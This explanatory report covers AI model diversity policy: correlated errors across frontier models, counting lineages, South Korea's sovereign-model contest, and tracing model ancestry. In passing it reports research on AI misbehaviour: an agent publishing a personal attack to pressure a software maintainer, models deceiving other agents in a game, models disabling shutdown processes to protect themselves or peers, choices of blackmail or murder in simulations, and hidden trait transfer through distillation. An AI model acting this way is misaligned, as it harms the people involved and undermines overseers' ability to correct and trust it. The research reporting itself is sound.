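# Policies for keeping frontier AI models and developers diverse

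## Why independent AI models might fail separately, and how independence is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these models, and a very large number of businesses, governments and individuals depend on them. Engineers know from other fields that when everyone relies on systems with the same origin, one hidden flaw can appear everywhere at once. This is called correlated failure, which means that several models fail together more often than they would by chance if they were independent.

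To keep the field varied, competition authorities can block mergers, and states can sponsor their own "sovereign models" so that they don't depend on foreign developers. Large buyers can maintain a second source, which is an additional supplier they keep able to deliver the same thing. Developers can publish their models or disclose what they built them from, and funders can back AI that works on different principles. Others favor consolidation, which means merging frontier development into one or a few projects, because they think fewer projects are easier to guard. Two questions apply to each diversity policy, namely whether it adds an independent model or only another supplier, and how much security, money or speed it sacrifices. Answering the first requires defining some terms and using basic probability.

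### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then adapts it for use through post-training, which shapes its behaviour and skills. Post-training draws on human preferences or expert annotations. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that these are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have good reason to let other language models write the annotations and grade the outputs.

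Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a more direct way for separately built models to become related. It does not require the other model's weights, and between related models it can carry over traits that nobody can see in the outputs. The most direct way is to start from somebody else's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. Models descended from the same base model's weights form a lineage, so a company that downloads an open-weight model, post-trains it and sells it under a new name adds a supplier but not a new lineage.

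The flaw that worries people most is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives a real-world example. An autonomous AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a chart-drawing software library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

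### Companies, lineages and behaviour

Policy debates tend to conflate the number of companies, the number of base-model lineages, and how differently the models behave. The number of companies matters for prices and for keeping a service running when a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. But a flaw in a base model's weights can pass to every company that builds on them, so the number of lineages is the relevant count for this kind of flaw. Models from separate lineages may still behave alike, because their developers read the same research and train on much of the same web data.

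The number of companies can be a badly misleading measure of independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X V3. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Counting lineages is better, but a plain count gives a lineage that nobody uses the same weight as one that everybody uses. The effective number of lineages, which is one divided by the sum of the squared usage shares, corrects for this. Suppose four lineages hold 60, 20, 10 and 10% of usage. The squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, and 1 / 0.42 is about 2.4. Four equal lineages would score 4. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure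 market concentration. Now suppose the model with 20% descends from the weights of the model with 60%. There are still four companies, but the shares by lineage are 80, 10 and 10%, and the effective number drops to about 1.5. The measure therefore depends on public knowledge of which models were built on which, and it doesn't measure whether two lineages behave differently.

### A shared cause in numbers

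Diversity among AI models is appealing mostly because independent flaws are unlikely to affect every model at once. In a hypothetical example, four models each have a 10% chance of carrying some dangerous flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that all four have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

Now let a fifth of each model's risk come from a cause common to all four, say a poisoned document that every developer collected from the web. This fifth is the shared-cause fraction: the part of each model's failure probability that comes from causes common to all the models. The common cause strikes with probability 0.02 and takes down all four models together. If it does not strike, each model still has a chance of about 0.082 of failing for reasons of its own, which keeps the total for each model at 10%. The chance that all four fail is then

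0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁴ ≈ 0.02

This is two hundred times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Adding models, even up to eight, shrinks the already negligible second term but leaves the 0.02 unchanged.

| | All models fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Four models, independent | 0.01% | 34% |
| Four models, shared cause | 2% | 30% |
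| Eight models, independent | 0.000001% | 57% |
| Eight models, shared cause | 2% | 50% |

Advocates of diversity mention the right-hand column less. Every additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. A shared cause slightly lowers the figures in this column, because it makes the models more likely to fail together.

The value of diversity depends on how many models have to fail before anyone gets hurt. Diversity helps when serious harm requires most of them to fail, as when a hospital can switch to another model if its usual one breaks down, or when several models check each other's work. The chance that at least three of the four fail is 0.4% with independent flaws and 2.2% with the shared cause, both far below the 10% risk of relying on one model. If one bad model can cause the harm, by escaping control or helping somebody build a weapon, four developers are worse than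 one with the same individual risk. Much of the case for a single project rests on harms of this kind.

### How alike current models are

The shared-cause fraction for dangerous flaws is unknown, but researchers can measure how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. Raw agreement is not a useful measure of this, because two accurate models agree most of the time by both being right.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in Helm, a test suite from Stanford, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been random. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%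 by chance. Chance is a low baseline, because people who write exam questions choose tempting wrong options. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. They also agreed more if both were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

They then simulated a labour market with 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so not all of the difference is a failure.

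Goel and colleagues confirmed the pattern for accurate models with a stricter measure. They take the observed agreement between two models, counting the probability that each model gives to every answer, and call it c_obs. They work out the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, c_exp. Similarity is then

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

which is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would and 1 for complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five brackets by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its bracket, so that distillation or further training within one company would not distort the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. They could not establish why. Harder questions explained little of it, and models with an unusual architecture did not seem to escape the trend. The measurements cover only multiple-choice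 questions.

Newer models follow the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judge which of two responses was better. The models were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same items. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher average error correlation, 0.77, for predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event misleads every forecaster, but the same paper puts the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

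Two studies help show how much is gained by taking the models from different companies or families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements, using two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers on standard benchmarks. The error correlations from both papers, and from Hossain and colleagues, are as follows.

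| Study and test | Same family or provider | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The benefit is small, and it disappears among the frontier judges. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, models from the same family were also not detectably more correlated than models from different families.

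A lower correlation also buys less safety than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues write the chance that two models accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The first term is what independent errors would give, and the second is the excess from shared errors. Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time if independent and 5% of the time at worst, so in principle there is a lot to gain. In their data, going to a different family changed the rate of joint false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one classifier, and from 8.4% to 8.9%, the wrong direction, with the other. Between individual pairs of models the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A buyer would do better to test the specific pair than to go by the names of the companies.

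Hossain and colleagues did find one combination with nearly separate errors. Frontier judges and much weaker open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because the errors of two models with very different error rates cannot correlate perfectly, but the maximum possible correlation with the rates in this experiment is about 0.5, far above 0.07. However, a mixed panel of eleven judges was less accurate by majority vote than the three judges from different companies, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

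With more than two models, researchers often convert the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes. For k models with average correlation ρ, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. This measure is based on errors, so it can differ widely from the effective number of lineages, which is based on usage shares. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from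 the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion.

Pairwise correlations can still understate the risk that all models fail together. Three models could each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, yet all three might fail together a quarter of the time or never. Chen proves that for three or more models, the pairwise figures do not determine how often all of them fail, and also measures that rate directly. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the full set of pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The measured rate is the closest published equivalent to the floor in the four-model example, but it rests on only 17 problems, and all the models may fail a problem just because it is very hard.

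Some evidence runs against the idea that the best models are always the most alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, most models' deviations from the desired answer had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. Researchers also disagree about open-ended writing, where some had described models' responses to creative prompts as an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of the measured similarity would appear in any set of answers to the same prompt, and that different prompting reliably increases variety. They still find some similarity under a stricter comparison, and they leave the larger question open.

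The four-model example uses a shared-cause fraction of one fifth, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between any two models. That is modest compared with the correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 measured between frontier judges' errors. If dangerous flaws were as closely correlated, the chance of all four models failing would be 4 to 6% instead of 2%. Nobody has shown that they are, and a dangerous flaw, which is a lasting property of a model, may have different causes from one wrong exam answer among thousands.

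### Misbehaviour across developers

Experiments that give models a chance to misbehave come closer to the real concern. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game on Minecraft in which four AI agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to an agent that does not have to share it, and the fourth is a death room. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody instructs it to deceive the others. The informed agent can reach the top score whether or not it deceives. Casey and colleagues tested eight models from four developers in the informed role, 49 times each. All eight deceived in at least some runs, and 73% of all runs involved deception.

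Deception rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. They also varied widely within companies, from 59 to 100% for the Claude models and from 6 to 90% for the GPT models. The models deceived in different ways, too. The two most capable Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok most often kept quiet or went along with a plan that would send somebody there. (Casey and colleagues count such silence as deception, which is a broad definition.) But when the rules were changed so that all the agents learned that one of them knew the location, deception collapsed in six of the eight models.

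*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* documents another shared tendency: every model tested, from six developers, disobeyed instructions in order to protect itself or another model, for instance by disabling a shutdown process. By contrast, *From 8B to Frontier* found large differences among 22 models from nine developers in simulated cases of blackmail, espionage and murder. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved in 0–1% of runs under every condition, while DeepSeek V3.2, from a Chinese developer, chose the lethal action in 100% of runs of the murder scenario. Anthropic fellows and researchers at the Thinking Machines Lab also generated over 300,000 scenarios that set two principles against each other, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company.

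These experiments suggest that models from many developers share a tendency to misbehave, but that its strength varies a great deal and probably depends on post-training. If so, two developers with different post-training may be somewhat independent in this respect even if their models make the same mistakes in exams. But if all developers copied the same remedy, the remaining failures would be more alike.

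### The argument for an ecosystem of competing systems

A group led by Hector Zenil of King's College London argues that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and that society should therefore cultivate many AI agents with different and partly conflicting goals (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*). According to the university's announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), these agents would compete and cooperate, and if one became harmful, others would counterbalance it.

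In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues base their impossibility proof on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They imagine an AI agent that runs an arbitrary program internally. If the program stops, the agent's outputs settle, and if it never stops, the outputs keep changing. A method that could tell for every agent whether its outputs settle could therefore also tell for every program whether it stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

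This works as a proof about all possible agents, but it does not show that misalignment is inevitable. Engineers routinely prove things about particular programs even though no method works for every program, and a developer needs assurance only about the system it actually builds. Settling down is also different from being aligned, since an agent could settle on harmful behaviour or keep varying harmlessly. The supplement adds that the same proof makes steering an AI "equally impossible". If that were true, it would count just as much against steering an ecosystem of agents, which the policy requires.

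The step from impossibility to diversity also depends on a claim in the supplement that the probability of all n agents adopting harmful behaviour falls exponentially as n grows, provided that the agents are independent and have "orthogonal objectives", meaning unrelated goals. This is the multiplication from the four-model example, and it assumes independence without showing it. If the agents share any cause of harmful behaviour, the probability stops falling at some floor, and studies of current models find that they have a great deal in common. Commercial developers don't aim for unrelated goals either, since they mostly want to build a capable assistant that customers will pay for. The calculation also covers only the case in which every agent turns harmful. Where one harmful agent is enough to cause the harm, adding agents increases the risk unless the others can reliably stop it, and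 models that protect each other from shutdown are unlikely to do so reliably.

The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, presented its experiment as a test of whether this works with current models. The experiment had ten debates on ethical questions, with 1,029 comments in total. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude debated with a human provocateur, and open models debated with each other, two of them instructed to be subversive. The commercial models rarely changed their positions. The open models often did and produced a wider range of opinions, which the published paper interprets as resilience. But the variety came largely from agents instructed to provoke it, and no debate contained a harmful act for the other agents to prevent. The paper concedes that such divergence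 "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

A weaker version of the argument holds without a theorem. Developers cannot currently rule out a dangerous flaw in any model, so it is reasonable to avoid depending on a single one, at least where a working alternative would limit the damage. How much protection this gives depends on the shared-cause fraction, which the debates did not measure.

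## South Korea's contest to build its own foundation models

South Korea is paying domestic companies to train their own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many uses. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. The project is a useful case for diversity policy because the ministry had to decide what makes a model independent, and it expelled one of the country's best-known technology companies for not meeting its standard.

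One reason to want a sovereign model is that foreign suppliers may cut off access. Kan, Wang and Patel point out in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026) that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and they expect access to frontier models to become more restricted. A downloaded copy of a foreign open-weight model protects against this until it becomes outdated, but only a new lineage, trained from scratch, avoids the flaws in the original weights. Companies often have little commercial reason to start one because adapting an existing model is much cheaper, so public money could plausibly add lineages that the market would not.

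However, a new lineage of models can still behave much like the old ones. Few people might use a national model that is clearly worse than the foreign ones, and a national model that reaches the frontier adds another model that could cause serious harm by itself.

### Five teams and a shared budget

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to drop one team roughly every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and to support those two through 2027. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

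According to Kan and colleagues, in the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, chips used to train models, from SK Telecom and Naver and distributed them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all five teams shared. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data. The government offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The whole project had a budget of about $350 million, which is tiny compared with what the US labs spend.

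Buying the data once for everybody saved money, but it also gave all the teams a common cause of failure.

The ministry scored the models out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests), 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user evaluation. In the first round, ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users tried websites built on the models, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

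### What "from scratch" meant

Digital Today reported that the ministry's guidance required a domestic model whose developer had done everything from the design to the first large-scale training. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model did not qualify. Teams could use open-source designs, but they had to reinitialise the weights (replace them with fresh starting values) and retrain the model on data they had obtained themselves.

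This is a test of lineage rather than behaviour, and resetting the weights does not by itself rule out distillation.

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and the ministry eliminated NC AI because of its score. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it for using encoders from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns images or sound into numbers that the language model can process. Digital Today calls the vision encoder's version "Qwen 2.4", which is probably a mistake for Qwen 2.5, since Alibaba's numbering went from 2 to 2.5.

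The facts were easy to settle because Naver's technical report mentioned the encoders. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Naver had used the encoders' weights unchanged, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor, but the ministry refused to consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. It is less clear whether Naver broke a rule it could have known. Ryu said that the guidelines contained examples and that, as far as he knew, Naver had never asked. Kan and colleagues say that the government was unclear at first about what teams could borrow and decided only after they had submitted their models.

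Naver's exclusion looks harsh as a judgement about lineage. Its product could have inherited a flaw in Qwen's encoder, such as a weakness to manipulated images, but not a flaw in Qwen's language model. A ministry that cared mainly about diversity might have given Naver a few months to replace the encoders. The best defence of the decision is that a rule without exceptions is easier to enforce, and that another team might have borrowed something more important.

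Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the from-scratch rule should not be central, because what matters is the right to modify and operate the model. He has a good point if the goal is secure access, but control over a model does not remove the flaws it inherited.

Upstage faced a more serious accusation, that its Solar Open 100B might be a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Ko Suk-hyun, head of the company Sionic AI, suggested this after comparing the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale signals inside the network. He found a cosine similarity of 96.8%, where 100% means the two sets of weights are exactly proportional.

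This is weak evidence. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, which makes any two sets look alike. Two unrelated lists of numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 have a cosine similarity of about

1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

A Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first, would be close to zero for the same two lists.

Upstage answered at a public session on 2 January, which KoreaTechDesk described. It showed its training logs, saved copies of the model from different stages, and an error curve that started high and fell gradually, as expected of a model trained from random weights. It also said that a Pearson test had found no common pattern and that only 0.0004% of its parameters matched the Chinese model's. These were the company's own figures, but the ministry's experts also reviewed training logs, and Upstage advanced. The evaluators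 did criticise it for not properly acknowledging open-source models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026).

The complaint against SK Telecom ended less clearly. Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director general for AI policy, said that the company had faced similar criticism and that evaluators had reflected all such issues in their scores, but that the criticism was not an absolute criterion. This explains why SK Telecom stayed in the contest, but outsiders can learn little from it about where the company's weights came from. They could learn more from technical tests of ancestry, at least where the weights are public.

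Because two teams were out instead of one, the ministry held an extra selection. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the large internet company Kakao declined to enter, and the startup Motif Technologies won the place.

### The top benchmark score finishes last

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, which had fewer than 30 employees, and kept the other three teams. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, which was the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China.

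Motif filed an objection. It wanted the ministry to publish and explain the detailed scores, but did not ask to return to the contest, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry had been withholding the scores to avoid harming the companies. It released them on 27 August after the other teams agreed, and *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) printed them in full.

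| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 points in the official score, but this was only because the 100-point index counted for 25 points. The user evaluation hurt Motif's result the most. If users had given Motif the 18.1 points they gave Upstage, Motif would have finished with 69.8 and LG would have been eliminated instead.

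Forty-nine experienced AI users and 185 members of the public scored the models, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. They knew which company had made each model, and nobody has established how much the companies' names affected their scores. Officials had doubted that hiding the names would work, because testers can often identify a model by asking it questions. By November, they were nevertheless discussing a blind test for the third round with the remaining teams.

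The expert scores are also hard to interpret. Kan and colleagues found the criteria opaque, with headings such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact" that seem to favour large companies. They heard that reviewers feared Motif's technology might go abroad through foreign investors, which is odd because the contest requires teams to publish their technical components.

The ministry did not rely on benchmarks because it wanted models that people would use and because the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test, and rumours of this circulated before the results. The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, but critics replied that the firm sees only a model's outputs and cannot check how the developer trained it, as 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크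 비중 낮춰야*, reported.

Even so, it's hard to believe that Motif 3 was the least valuable of the four models. A contest that rewards companies for having existing customers and large partners will tend to eliminate lesser-known ones, which is a flaw in a policy meant to produce alternatives.

### New lineages, some distance from the frontier

The contest produced independent base models, at least by the ministry's test. Four teams trained models from reset weights and published them in July 2026. It is harder to tell how many of these models would have existed without state support. Kan and colleagues note that SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared, and Motif released its first small model in June 2025, before it joined the contest. The money probably did more to enlarge and improve these model families than to create them.

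These models are not at the frontier. Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China, but it still trails the leading Chinese ones. The three surviving teams' models score 10 to 16 points below Motif 3 on the index, and the same analysts say that a 10-point gap has almost always meant a step change in capability. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon conceded in August that the project needed more work before its models would be ready for immediate use in industry and academia.

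Being behind may have one advantage. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models and much weaker ones make nearly separate errors, so a Korean model might be a useful check on a foreign one for tasks that both can do. This is speculation until somebody measures it, and the contest's three scoring categories did not include comparing the models' errors with those of foreign models. As Korean models improve, their errors may also become more like those of other models.

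How much the new lineages add also depends on how many people use them. Suppose three foreign lineages divide a market equally, which gives an effective number of 3. If two Korean models each take 1% of usage, the number rises only to 3.12. If each takes 10%, it rises to 4.29.

The government is trying to create that demand through "AI for All", a programme that will offer the public free chatbots and agents built on Korean models. The ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, the telecoms company KT and Kakao to run it. Its 2027 budget is 250 billion won, enough for about 10 million daily users, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The programme probably does more for the effective number of lineages in Korea than another round of training would, and it supports two companies outside the contest. A consortium led by Naver Cloud also won a separate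 government project for a cybersecurity model in September, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

The contest has been inexpensive. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The contest has probably done little harm to security so far, because anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can already download a stronger Chinese one. That would change if a Korean developer published a frontier model. The main drawback has been the time the contest takes. The project was due to divide its resources among several teams for well over a year, while the models it was trying to match kept improving.

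### From several teams to one large programme

In September 2026, Korean media reported that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final round. Bae replied that the project would continue, but that Korea also had to pursue frontier AI. Officials said that the global competition had changed since April, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon disputed this explanation, writing that US and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project started and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

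On 2 October Ryu presented a separate frontier programme for 2027. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), with roughly 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private investors would have to match the government's investment. The state would take equity instead of giving grants, so that the public could share in any returns. One option is a special-purpose company, created only for this project, that could bring together the country's leading developers.

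The new goal is more modest than the old one, despite the larger budget. Ryu called parity with the richest US companies unrealistic, but thought the money could pay for a model close to the top Chinese open ones (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). He also called 95% of a frontier model a vague standard.

The ministry first considered giving the work to the two finalists of the existing contest. Bae told parliament on 23 October that it changed the plan because each finalist gets about 1,000 GPUs, and a jump to 10,000 or more would have looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The ministry will now hold an open call that other companies, including startups, can enter. At the same hearing, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha warned that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could become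 a monopoly for a favoured group. Bae said the ministry had not yet decided whether to create a special-purpose company.

Parliament passed the budget on 2 December, including 4.6 trillion won for the new model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). The ministry plans to choose the two finalists of the old contest in February 2027 and to start the frontier programme in March.

Ryu argues for narrowing the field because computing power is scarce. A frontier model needs a very large number of chips working together for months, so dividing them among five teams may produce five models that nobody prefers to a foreign one. He says the companies in the contest also told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says in Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model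 project* that he expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, and he wonders whether the older project would still be needed.

This argument is strong if Korea's aim is to have one highly capable model, but weaker if the aim is to get good value from limited resources. Motif trained the best of the four models with 768 GPUs, and its models and Upstage's were less than half the size of those from the two large companies. The government's share of the frontier programme would pay for about 230 efforts on the scale of Motif 3, although nobody should fund that many, and no number of models at Motif's level would equal a frontier model. Still, Motif's result suggests that a team's skill mattered at least as much as its chips. The ministry's judges placed the team with the best benchmark results last, and choosing the right developer becomes more important when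 the money is concentrated on one.

The planned allocation would undo much of the variety that the contest funded. If the formula for the effective number of lineages is applied to state-funded GPUs, three teams with 1,000 each score 3. If one frontier developer gets 10,000 and two other finalists keep 1,000 each, the score is 1.4, and it would be lower still if the formula accounted for the new chips' greater speed. Fewer separate teams will remain if a finalist also wins the frontier programme, or if several developers merge their work in a special-purpose company.

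Anyone can still download Motif 3 despite its elimination, but a line of models that gets no further training soon becomes too weak to replace a current model. Kan and colleagues think that Motif may have to leave Korea to find money and computing power. Ryu himself admits that the contest stigmatised the companies it eliminated. An Kwang-seop of Sejong University argues in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, that what happens to the eliminated teams in the following six months will show whether the government wants an ecosystem, as it says.

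The government could keep some of them going without spending much. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University has proposed that it reserve a fixed number of its GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. Reserving a tenth of the new purchase would provide 1,000 chips, more than Motif had.

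## Tracing which model was built from which

In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 and described it as frontier-level. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, within hours a user intercepted the software's traffic and found the model's identifier in it. Cursor then confirmed the finding, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, was also built from Kimi K2.5.

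Cursor did change the model a good deal. It continued the first stage of training, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on realistic programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Even so, a customer who bought Composer as a precaution against flaws in Kimi would have had two suppliers whose models shared a base. The discovery was also lucky, because Cursor could easily have used a different identifier.

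Before counting two models as independent, a buyer or regulator needs to know whether they share starting weights, whether one learned from the other's outputs, whether both learned from the same third model, and whether their developers bought data from the same suppliers. Ordinary tests of behaviour may miss the risk that such connections create.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction.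 When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, and a small change to those weights gave the teacher its trait, then training the student to imitate the teacher tends to push the student's weights in a similar direction, even if the training material is unrelated to the trait. There is no such guarantee if the student started from different weights.

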